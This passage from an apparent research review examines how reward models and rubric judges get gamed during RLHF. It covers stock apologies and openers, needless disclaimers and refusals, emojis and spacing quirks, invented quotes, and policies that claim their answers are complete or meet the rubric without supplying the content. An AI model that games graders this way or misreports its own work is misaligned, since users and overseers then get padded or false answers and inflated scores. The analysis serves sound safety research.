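The odds ratio of 161 is not very meaningful. If every matching response was the chosen one, the ratio is infinite unless the analyst applies a correction, and the corrected value depends on the correction used and the number of examples. It is safer to read 161 as "always, in this sample". The sample may also be small, since the tool accepts patterns with as few as five matches.

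The two rows for personal information suggest that the refusal matters more than the apology. A refusal phrase always went with the chosen response, while an apologetic word did so 83% of the time. The comparison is rough because many refusal phrases contain an apology. The right response in a safety test is often a refusal, so "sorry" can predict the label just because it marks the refusal. Scoring "I can't help with that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" with the same reward model would isolate the effect of the apology.

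Even if the pattern is only an association, it affects how far developers can trust RewardBench 2 to compare reward models. A reward model that gives extra credit for apologies will often pick the right response in the Safety portion. A good score there therefore can't rule out an excessive preference for apologies, which would cause problems on harmless requests.

Complaints about this spillover go back to the first widely used chatbots. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra list verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging among ChatGPT's problems. They argue that reward models score phrases that don't help the user too highly, and that reinforcement learning then exploits the error. They also cite Llama 2, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because it confused stopping a program with killing a living creature.

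Lambert and Calandra use these cases to illustrate a position, and they do not measure how common the cases were or trace them to particular rewards. Their list does not include apologizing, although "I apologize for the confusion" is probably the most familiar way a chatbot expresses self-doubt.

Needless apologies can mislead users as well as waste their time. Suppose an assistant says that February has 29 days in a leap year, and the user asks whether it is sure. If the reply begins "I apologize for the confusion", the user may reasonably think the first answer was wrong, even though the next sentence repeats it. An apology is useful after a real mistake because it lets the user know to discard the earlier answer.

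The most striking stock opening in the lie-detector experiment was an expression of regret. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that nearly all responses from the smallest Qwen policy began with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later introduced another point with "However".

"Nearly all" may be too strong, since the judge's summary uses the word "frequently." The paper also prints two responses from a version of this policy trained with a detector that caught only about 60% of lies, and neither follows the full template. One begins "Yes, Aurora was not an original design." The habit may well have depended on the training conditions.

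Many of the templated responses were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned a style that earned high reward regardless of content. The style may have earned high reward because honest responses in this dataset often deliver bad news, and "unfortunately" is a normal word for doing so. In one training example, the truthful response admits that a company's software has "unfortunately been promoting misinformation", while the deceptive one says it is performing well. When the detector catches most lies, truthful responses usually win the comparison, so a reward model could learn to favor the word "unfortunately" as well as honesty.

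Scoring the same responses with and without "Unfortunately" would test that explanation. Showing that reinforcement learning made the feature more common would also require knowing its rate beforehand. That rate may not always have been low. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered one question with "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose" both before and after reinforcement learning, and the two answers are otherwise almost identical.

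The KL limit alone isn't enough to determine how much the Qwen habit grew. Training held the divergence from the earlier model close to 0.15. If this means 0.15 nats per response, an opening that appears in 95% of responses after training must have appeared in roughly 75% or more before it. If it is an average per token, the divergence could total 7.5 nats over a 50-token response, and the opening could have appeared in fewer than 0.1% of responses before training.

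A regretful opening can be appropriate. In one of the Qwen examples, a manager asks about labour compliance, and the response opens with "Unfortunately" before disclosing that a factory employs children under 14. The word is justified and perhaps too mild. The template is more obvious at the end of the response, where "However" introduces a maintenance plan for next week.

### Restating the request

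Restating the question could earn reward by making a response longer. It also repeats words from the prompt, which might lead a reward model to score the response as on topic. Writing out the task may also help the policy answer the right question. If so, the reward would favour restating because it leads to better answers, and removing the habit could make them worse.

Direct measurements of these effects are hard to find. The closest is a small demonstration in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which points towards a penalty. Its reward model, based on Qwen3-32B, scores unfinished responses, showing how the score changes as the text grows. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the answer "Rome" received the highest final score of five candidates. "It is Rome" scored lower. Its score fell over the first two words, then rose sharply at "Rome".

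In the same demonstration, the score for "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" fell as the extra phrase began and partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be accurate. This reward model therefore scored the bare answer highest, whereas the annotator in Lambert's example preferred a fuller answer about Paris.

This result comes from one question and one reward model. "It is" also hardly restates the question, and "The capital of Italy is Rome" would have been a better test. The result shows that a reward model need not favour every added word, but it is too narrow to predict how reward models score restatements in general.

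Zhao and colleagues provide a little more evidence, also indirect. To train a judge to resist empty openers, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it a wrong answer. Both examples they print restate the task. One says that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations.

Adding these examples to the judge's training data brought its acceptance of empty openers close to zero, and it still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. The examples show that a model asked to reason step by step may begin by restating the problem, but not how often it does so or whether reinforcement learning makes the habit more common. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure restatements separately from other openers, so it is unclear how much reward the original judges would have given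 a restatement.

None of this establishes that readers dislike restatements, and whether they do likely depends on the request. A restatement gives the reader a chance to catch a misreading, which matters most when an agent is about to spend an hour on a task. Someone who has asked four questions at once may also need restatements to see which one each paragraph answers.

Restating the question can be part of a clear answer. "February has 29 days in a leap year" repeats most of the question, but it is a complete sentence that the user can paste into an email, unlike "29". "You're asking how many days February has in a leap year" only repeats the request, and a writer could delete it without loss. A study that counted both as restatements would mix ordinary clear answers with a possible quirk.

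## Summary paragraphs, filler and claims about the answer's own quality

Chatbots also add things to their answers such as sign-offs, offers of further help, disclaimers, closing summaries and assurances that the answer is complete. An ordinary reward model may give these additions higher scores for the same reasons that it does so for stock openings. A rubric can reward them more directly, because most of its criteria award points for something the response contains.

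### Sign-offs, asides and offers of help

Wang and colleagues tested the phrase "Hope this helps!" as a possible reward-model quirk, using questions about debugging Python code. Three language models each added the phrase to sample replies, and the Skywork reward model scored those replies 0.88 to 0.96 higher on average, depending on which model did the editing. The phrase did not qualify as a quirk because it failed the final test, in which its win rate with an LLM judge was 50% in all three sets.

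A bonus of 0.92 is still large enough to take a phrase from 0.1% of responses to about 91% when β = 0.1, as in the earlier example. But the exact phrase never appeared in the sampled replies from six open models, so training a similar policy might produce almost no examples to reward.

The other candidate from the Python questions was a "Notes:" section in each docstring (the comment that documents a function), listing assumptions and edge cases. Across the three editing models, its bonus from the reward model ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, and its win rate with the judge ranged from 35% to 50%. Neither the bonus nor the low win rate was statistically significant after correcting for the 17 candidates tested. The content of such notes probably matters more than their presence, since a warning that a function fails on empty lists is useful to a programmer.

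Both candidates had passed an earlier validation round, in which the judge did seem to penalize them. A search through many candidates will turn up some that look bad by chance, so the final test on new prompts deserves more weight. Seven of the 17 candidates failed that test.

Two more of the 17 are examples of redundant additions. One was explaining terms in brackets. When a user asks for a short answer on whether the assistant has any subjective experience, the edited reply explains "self-awareness" as "(subjective experience)". The other was adding a suggestion to replies about conspiracy theories that the user see a mental health professional if the topic is distressing. In one pair, the user is convinced that the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba. Nothing in that message suggests fear, though mental health advice could matter a great deal to a frightened user.

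None of the 17 candidates was a closing summary or a general offer of help. Either may still affect Skywork's scores, because the search covered only 20 topics and could easily have missed features that were rare in the sampled replies.

Some of those replies did include offers of help. One refuses a request and then asks, "Is there anything else I can help you with?", which adds almost nothing because a user can always send another message. Another declines to judge a governor's handling of protests but offers to explain crowd control or community engagement, which at least tells the user what the assistant is willing to discuss. Counting the two together would have the same problem as counting every "Certainly".

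### Why checklists invite additions

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the rubric for a prompt as a single estimate of what matters in the answer, and describes exploitation as overfitting to that estimate. It also notes that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, because a sentence that barely meets a criterion earns the same credit as a careful explanation.

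A rubric writer can list the symptoms that a medical answer should mention, but can't foresee every way the answer might ramble or mislead. Most criteria therefore reward what an answer includes. An added sentence raises the reward if it meets a criterion and usually leaves it unchanged otherwise. Over many updates, a policy can learn to keep adding sentences that might meet a criterion.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures this imbalance. Researchers at Scale AI had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

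Most of the criteria that reward a response for including something concern substance, and factual content accounts for about 71% of the total weight. The 90.2% figure therefore shows only how little of the reward depends on leaving things out, not how much the rubrics reward filler.

To test what training on such rubrics does, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge that supplied the reward. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared answers from the trained policy and the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

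The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric raised their completeness rating from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered their conciseness rating from 5.71 to 2.80. Their ratings also fell by 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

The two percentages depend somewhat on how one handles ties. Among the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, majority votes favoured the trained policy 86% of the time with the rubric and the starting model 82% of the time without it. Both results occurred together on 70% of those prompts, a wide enough margin that the counting rule hardly matters.

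The instructions for judging without a rubric are a more serious concern. They included a separate conciseness score, described the worst answers as having "extreme padding, repetition, or bloat", and ranked a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These standards are sensible, but they direct attention to the faults that this kind of training tends to produce. No human readers compared the answers, so the study doesn't show how many patients or doctors would have made the same choice.

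Other results in the study point in the same direction. All three judges separately preferred the starting model. The trained policy also wrote longer answers on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, though the growth was smaller (1.7 times) and conciseness fell by only 1.38. The researchers consider the weaker effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall in conciseness, because the policy never trained on them and the judges who rated conciseness never saw them. Differences between the prompts are a more likely reason.

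### Stock disclaimers

Disclaimers are the only kind of stock addition that the Scale AI researchers tracked separately. The table shows how often the answers met each type of criterion before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The last column is each type's weight multiplied by its change.

| What the criterion covers | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added to total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
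| Specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Avoiding something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Checked correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |

Disclaimer criteria had the largest rise of any type. They carried 8.4% of the weight but supplied about a fifth of the total gain of 13.5 points. One reason may be that they are easy to satisfy. One, for example, requires the response to advise consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action. A single sentence can do that for almost any medical question, whereas a criterion about blood volume in pregnancy requires a specific fact. The same sentence can earn reward on thousands of prompts, so training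 reinforces it much as it reinforces a stock opening.

The average safety score from judges without the rubric fell from 5.76 to 5.61, even though the policy met more than twice as many of the disclaimer criteria. The high starting score left limited room for improvement, and the answers also contained more errors after training, but the extra disclaimers don't seem to have made them look safer to these judges.

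This comes close to showing that the reward favored disclaimers and that the policy learned to write more of them. But the measurement covers only prompts whose rubrics called for a disclaimer, and it doesn't show how often the policy warned people who didn't need a warning or whether readers minded. For someone who describes chest pain, "see a doctor now" may be the most important sentence in the answer.

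### Added length and closing summaries

The medical experiment is good evidence that rubric training can make answers longer and, according to capable judges, more cluttered. It is weak evidence about any particular kind of filler because the researchers didn't count closing summaries, sign-offs or offers of help.

Such phrases are unlikely to account for most of the growth. The average answer gained almost 3,700 characters, and a 100-character disclaimer would be less than 3% of that. Much of the new text consisted of factual claims, some of them false. For a given prompt, answers from later in training that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), but the researchers present this only as an association. To show that the presence criteria caused the growth, they would have to train again with different weights or with criteria that penalize clutter.

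This explanation doesn't quite fit closing summaries, because a yes-or-no criterion gives reward only once. If the body of an answer has already stated a fact, repeating it at the end should earn nothing. A summary can still earn reward if the rubric requires a conclusion, as in the earlier example where a last sentence repeating the fact earned an extra 0.3 points. It can also help if the judge missed the fact the first time. In 6.8% of its checks on medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge in other runs, failed to credit content that the panel had found. Repeating the main points would give such a judge a second chance to find them.

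That second possibility is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could delete the final paragraph from a set of answers and have the same judge score them again. If the scores dropped even though the deleted paragraphs contained nothing new, the judge would be rewarding repetition. They could run the same test on an ordinary reward model, which might reward the summary for its length alone.

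A judge instructed to guard against reward hacking may still overlook needless summaries. The grading prompt in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) withholds credit for several kinds of trick, including mechanical repetition meant to make an answer look thorough. It also tells the judge not to penalize headings, summaries or verbose organization. This is a reasonable way to avoid punishing clear writing, but a model can still score well while ending every answer with a needless paragraph.

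### Claims that the answer is correct

Some sentences earn credit by claiming that the answer contains something it doesn't, whereas a disclaimer at least contains the advice its criterion calls for. *OPD Before RL* prints three criteria that help illustrate this, from a rubric for the question "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?" A response earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7, 9 for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be reported with its temperature.

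A response that makes only the first point earns 10 of the 23 points, for a reward of 0.43. Suppose that it also ends with this invented sentence:

> The role of heat in ionization is fully explained, and the correct way to report pH is covered.

The sentence contains no chemistry. A careful judge would leave the reward at 0.43, but one that accepted the claim would raise it to 1.00. A sentence that stated the chemistry, such as "Splitting into ions absorbs heat," would have earned the 9 points in fewer words. The empty sentence is useful to the policy because it requires no knowledge of the chemistry. The policy also has no access to the rubric during training, so a blanket statement that the answer is complete may cover criteria it would never have predicted.

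Wang, Shi and colleagues observed this in a policy trained on science questions. They first trained a small model to imitate answers from a larger one that had access to the rubrics, then continued with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The policy's response included claims that the derivation had been presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria, and it received full marks. A policy trained by the researchers' preferred method wrote out actual formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

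A search of 4,096 responses from step 600 of training flagged 3,082 (75.2%) for phrases that referred to the rubric or vouched for the response's correctness, structure or length. The same judge then regraded the flagged responses under stricter instructions. It had to ignore bare claims of correctness and quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing from the response or was only a heading.

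The average score over all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Almost all of the drop came from the second grading, and the check on quotations accounted for less than 0.02. Since the unflagged responses kept their original scores, the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57.

The researchers didn't regrade the unflagged responses for comparison, so some of that loss may come from stricter grading in general. The score of the policy trained by their preferred method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but phrase matching had flagged just 1.7% of its responses. Its average could not have dropped by more than 0.017 whatever the judge decided, so the small change is weak evidence of the quality of the rest.

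A fairer comparison uses held-out questions, with GPT-4o-mini applying the trick-resistant prompt to every response. The policies that had started with imitation scored 0.682 and 0.815, depending on their size, while those trained by the preferred method scored 0.735 and 0.829. These scores don't contradict the fall to 0.404, since the responses and the judge were different, but they suggest that the damage varies considerably with the point in training and the judge.

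The false claims also made the reward less informative. By step 600, all eight responses to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases. The training method compares responses to the same prompt with one another, so when they all tie, the rubric score provides no reason to prefer a response with a real derivation.

Reinforcement learning probably amplified the habit rather than creating it. The larger model was prompted to maximize its rubric score without mentioning the rubric, and some of its answers may have contained assurances for the smaller model to copy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work by He and colleagues, who also saw models fool rubric judges with long self-evaluations and who proposed criteria to discourage this.

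In a second run, Wang, Shi and colleagues dropped the instruction to maximize the score, and the policy developed a different trick, which was to write plans for an answer. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" but no usable explanation, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. Late in that run, 42.6% of responses had at least five bullet points starting with words like "Discuss" or "Provide", and regrading those responses lowered the overall average from 0.677 to 0.362. This criterion can also match legitimate step-by-step advice, so the share of truly empty responses is uncertain.

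In both runs, the claims or plans stood in for missing content. The effect of ending a complete answer with "This fully answers your question" is less clear, though ordinary reward models may score that higher too. Fein and colleagues found that a bias related to overconfidence persists in high-quality reward models, and the candidates for Skywork included opening a political answer with a promise of objective analysis. But confident wording is not quite the same as vouching for one's own answer, and neither result isolates the effect of adding such a sentence to an answer that is already correct.

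## Emojis, odd spacing and pseudo-citations

An emoji, an exclamation mark or an extra space takes only one character, whereas a needless summary or a false claim of completeness takes at least a sentence. Deleting that character leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Links and quotations are harder to judge, because a real one lets the reader check a claim and a pseudo-citation only appears to. A pseudo-citation is a source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

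### Emojis, exclamation marks and links

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared how people, GPT-4 and six open preference models respond to emojis, exclamation marks and links. Their human data came from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better answer. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of the winning answers and 0.62% of the losing ones, exclamation marks in 18.5% and 15.8%, and links in 1.20% and 1.08%.

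Emojis were 18% more common in winning answers, exclamation marks 17% and links 11%. Length alone could explain these differences, because the winning answers were also 20% longer, and none of the three features was more common relative to length.

Zhang and colleagues' counts are too weak to support their conclusion that GPT-4, unlike people, prefers emojis and links. When GPT-4 was the judge, emojis were 42% more common in winning answers, but those answers were also 36% longer.

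Another, cleaner test of the preference models used counterfactual pairs. Zhang and colleagues had seven small chat models answer Chatbot Arena prompts, picked out answers that contained a given mark, and deleted it, which produced 200 pairs per mark. The table shows how often each preference model chose the version with the mark, counting ties as half. With a sample this size, any rate between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no preference.

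| Preference model | How it judges | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Compares two responses | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |
| Skywork-Critic | Compares two responses | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | Compares two responses | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% |
| ArmoRM | Scores each response | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| OffsetBias | Scores each response | 28% | 38% | 62% |
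| Zephyr | Scores each response | 26.5% | 72% | 58% |
| FsfairX | Scores each response | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |

GPT-4 chose the version with an emoji in 73.5% of pairs, rated the rest as ties and never chose the plain version. Its results for links were almost the same. People did not take this test, so it is unknown how they would judge a single emoji with everything else equal.

All three models that compare responses side by side favoured emojis, while none of the four that score one response at a time showed a clear preference for them. This is possibly because when two texts are nearly identical, the emoji is the only difference left to judge. But the models also had different training data, and seven models are too few to separate the two explanations.

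Training data seems to explain some of the preferences. FsfairX learned from 700,000 pairs in which emojis were slightly rarer in the preferred answers (0.49%) than in the rejected ones (0.61%), and it chose the version without emojis in 85% of the test pairs. Zhang and colleagues say that Zephyr's preferences also match its data, but the match is poor for emojis and exclamation marks. The preferred answers in Zephyr's training data had slightly more emojis and slightly fewer exclamation marks than the rejected ones, yet Zephyr usually chose responses without emojis and with exclamation marks.

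These win rates don't measure the size of the bonus. If a reward model scored the emoji version of every pair 0.01 higher, that version would win every time, but with β = 0.1 the bonus would raise the odds of an emoji by only about 10%.

Formatting can outweigh content. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers that correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and ranked the slightly more rigorous one first. After the researchers bolded headings and key terms in the other answer, GPT-4 ranked that one first. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't say how often it happens.

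Wang and colleagues ran their format check on Skywork-V2-8B, described earlier, to compare their method with these results. On a broad set of prompts, the model preferred bold text alone, which they note roughly agrees with the result for FsfairX. FsfairX strongly favoured bold text and penalized emojis and exclamation marks.

To make their pairs, Zhang and colleagues deleted emojis that a chat model had written, perhaps in a cheerful reply or a social media post. Wang and colleagues had language models add features to existing responses, where an emoji might fit less well. This placement could partly explain why emojis were less favored in the second study.

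Reward models differ in whether they favor emojis. A policy trained against FsfairX would probably use fewer of them, while one trained on GPT-4's choices would probably use more. A chatbot's emoji use is therefore a clue to the particular reward it was trained on.

Results from older reward models may also be out of date. *BiasReducer* describes the hard portion of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, as a test of conflicts between style and quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B scores 86.5% on this portion, compared with 56.9% for OffsetBias and 55.8% for ArmoRM. These scores combine several aspects of style, not just emojis, but they suggest that at least one newer reward model is much less affected by style.

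### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model acquires such a preference by deliberately introducing one, for bold text and lists rather than emojis. They took pairs labelled by GPT-4, removed every example containing the chosen format, and added counterfactual pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred.

When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and even a 0.14% share raised it to 71.5%.

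Emojis appeared in roughly 0.5% to 2% of responses in the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues counted, so a reward model can learn a strong preference about emojis even when they are rare. However, the planted pairs made the preference unusually easy to learn, because the response with the format always won and the two responses were otherwise identical. In the ordinary datasets, emojis were nearly as common in losing responses as in winning ones.

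Zhang and colleagues then optimized policies against a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists. As n increased in best-of-n sampling from a Llama 3 chat model, the share of selected responses containing bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable and the other less probable. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and those with the highest and lowest rewards formed a pair. In the offline version, the starting model generated all the responses in advance, while in the iterative version the policy generated a new set in each of three rounds. They also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

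The table shows the share of each policy's responses that contained bold text or a list. The last two rows show earlier models that Zhang and colleagues included for reference. Both had the same starting model but used reward models without the planted pairs.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO, planted preferences | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO, planted preferences | 26.9% | 55.6% |
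| PPO, planted preferences | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Earlier iterative DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Earlier PPO model | 7.85% | 57.4% |

Iterative DPO raised the odds of bold text about a hundredfold, while offline DPO raised them about twelvefold. Only about one in 270 of the starting model's responses contained bold text, so offline training had few examples to reinforce. With iterative DPO, the increase compounds from round to round, as in the goblin example.

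The earlier iterative DPO model used even more bold text, although nobody had tampered with its reward model. A planted preference is enough to produce the habit, but an ordinary reward model trained on ordinary data can also produce it.

None of these runs measured emoji use. A reward model that favours emojis would probably make a policy use more of them by the same process, but the experiment doesn't show that this happens or how large the increase would be.

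### The Llama 4 entry in Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of a chatbot using too many emojis arose on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch announcement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *llama 4*, credited an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on the site, where that version ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena.

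LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in these battles. The standard version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

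Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta has not explained how it trained this one. It may have used a reward model that favoured emojis, asked for a lively tone in a system prompt, or done something else.

The model tuned for human votes used many emojis and did well, but its answers were also longer and more heavily formatted, so the case doesn't show that the emojis won the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how models would rank if length and Markdown formatting made no difference. With that adjustment, the experimental model fell from second to fifth.

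Fifth place is still far above 32nd. The rankings date from different days, and The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often marginal. But a gap this large suggests that the two versions differed in more than length and formatting, perhaps in tone, answer quality, or both.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the adjustment to emojis and tone later that month. In their regression, a positive coefficient means that a feature is associated with winning votes. The coefficient was 0.2381 for answer length, 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0039, close to zero, for the number of emojis. After this adjustment, the experimental Llama model again fell, as did xAI's Grok-3, while Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

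This counts against the idea that voters reward emojis for their own sake, but emojis very likely affected the tone labels used in the analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned those labels after reading each answer in full, with instructions to consider enthusiasm and emotional expression. If an emoji wins votes by making an answer seem cheerful, the regression would attribute most of that effect to tone.

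In direct comparisons, very positive answers did beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Those figures are also observational, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and better answers may simply tend to be more positive. LMArena could have measured the effect of emojis directly by removing them from a random half of the experimental model's answers before showing the answers to voters.

### Extra spaces between words

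The Skywork reward model gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words, which Wang and colleagues call their most surprising result. This is much stranger than a preference for emojis, which a reward model might connect with friendliness. They found it by accident, through an automated search that proposes variations on earlier candidates. A typo in one sampled response led the search to try other typographical faults.

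| Step | Feature tested | Average change in reward | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Between steps 1 and 2, the reward model went from penalizing the fault to rewarding it. The last step earned a smaller bonus than the one before, but the judge rated it lower, and the search selected for both high reward and low judge ratings. Each figure comes from a small batch of prompts, so part of the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be chance.

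In one of these political prompts, a user asks whether a senator accused of hiding gold bars should step aside. The response and its triple-spaced copy have the same wording. Wang and colleagues also tried triple spacing on other topics, and the reward model scored it higher on most but not all of the conversational ones.

Nobody has explained why triple spacing raises the reward model's score. Preference data contains many ordinary typos, which labellers probably mark down, but triple-spaced prose is so rare that the model may never have learned that it is bad. That would explain the lack of a penalty, but not the higher score.

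None of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled had triple spaces, so a policy may never produce any for training to reinforce. The looser version in step 2 seems more likely to cause trouble, because models sometimes put two spaces after a full stop or use spaces to line up columns. Training could build the habit gradually if each stray space earned a little reward, whereas a bonus given only when every gap was wide would require the policy to produce the whole pattern by chance first.

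Developers could distinguish between these possibilities by scoring the same response with one, ten or all of its gaps widened. They shouldn't count on users to report the habit, because web pages normally display several spaces in a row as one.

### Invented details

The same search found habits that a policy could pick up far more easily. Wang and colleagues wrote one set of prompts about plausible-sounding events that never happened, such as a video game update that secretly let console and PC players play together. The search's candidates for these prompts included quoting a named official without giving a source, and claiming to have looked something up and reporting the results. About 1.6% of the sampled responses already contained such a quotation, and 14.8% claimed to have looked something up.

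In one pair, a user asks whether a newspaper called the Continental Times printed a correction. The original response says only that it can't provide information about specific articles. The edited version adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false." In another edited response, a game studio announces that it can't verify information about its own game.

Based on these examples, the researchers tested a broader feature, adding specific details about the fictitious event that were false but not obviously wrong. They wrote the feature's description before seeing the final test results. The additions raised the reward by an average of 2.52 ± 0.51, but the LLM judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs.

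This bonus is nearly three times the one for "Hope this helps!" Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 implies that people would choose the invented version about 93% of the time. Wang and colleagues speculate that such rewards may be one reason RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate, an effect Wen and colleagues found in 2024.

The reward model may have been responding to specificity rather than evidence. Many of the original responses were short and unhelpful, and the invented details made them more specific. The researchers told the rewriting models to keep the length and style roughly constant and not to turn refusals into answers, which limits this problem but can't remove it. Adding true details to responses about real events would show how much of the 2.52 is a general reward for being specific.

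*RewardExplainer* (2026) reports similar candidates for another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of responses, its method identified six features that might earn undeserved reward, including polished or prestigious language and numerical statements of uncertainty. A claim such as "accurate to within 5%" is useful only if somebody has measured the error, but it makes an answer look rigorous either way.

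### Why the look of evidence earns reward

An ordinary reward model receives only a prompt and a response. Its training may let it detect some false claims, such as a famous novel credited to the wrong author, but it can't open a link or search a newspaper's archive. Suppose two responses are identical except that one cites a real but obscure article and the other cites an article that doesn't exist. If the reward model's training gave it no information about either article, it has no basis for scoring the responses differently.

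What it can learn is how much citations that look like this one are worth on average. As an invented example, suppose that labellers check every source, that a real citation adds 1 to the value of a response, and that a fake one subtracts 1. If 80% of the citations in the training data are real, the average value is

> 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The reward model therefore gives about 0.6 to any plausible citation, real or fake. Inventing a source is easier for a policy than remembering one, so the share of real citations may fall during training. If it falls to 20%, the average citation is worth −0.6, but the reward model still gives 0.6 because its training has ended.

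Being unable to look things up only partly explains a model's failure to reject invented details. The LLM judge in the test of invented details compared the same pairs of texts and rejected most of the inventions. A model can learn to discount precise but unsupported claims, even if it can't check them.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4 chose the version with a link in 74.5% of pairs and never chose the version without one. Small models wrote the links, probably without looking them up, so some may have been dead or invented. The study did not separate working links from broken ones, so its result shows a preference for links in general, not for fake ones specifically.

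One of their examples comes closer to a fake reference. A user asks for sentences from reliable sources such as The Guardian or Forbes that contain the phrase "There are great options". The preferred answer gives two sentences, one credited to each publication, with no headline, date or link. The losing answer says it can't provide word-for-word excerpts. The preferred answer may have won because it at least attempted the task, but a reader can't easily check whether either sentence was ever published.

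### Citations and human voters

Human voters have the same problem unless they follow the links. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a version of Chatbot Arena in which both chatbots could search the web. They collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes over seven weeks, then added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, much as style control does.

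Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. All else equal, a one-unit lead in citations on the study's normalized scale corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, the researchers also checked whether the citations supported the answers. An automated pipeline split each answer into claims, fetched the page cited for each claim, and had a language model label the page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

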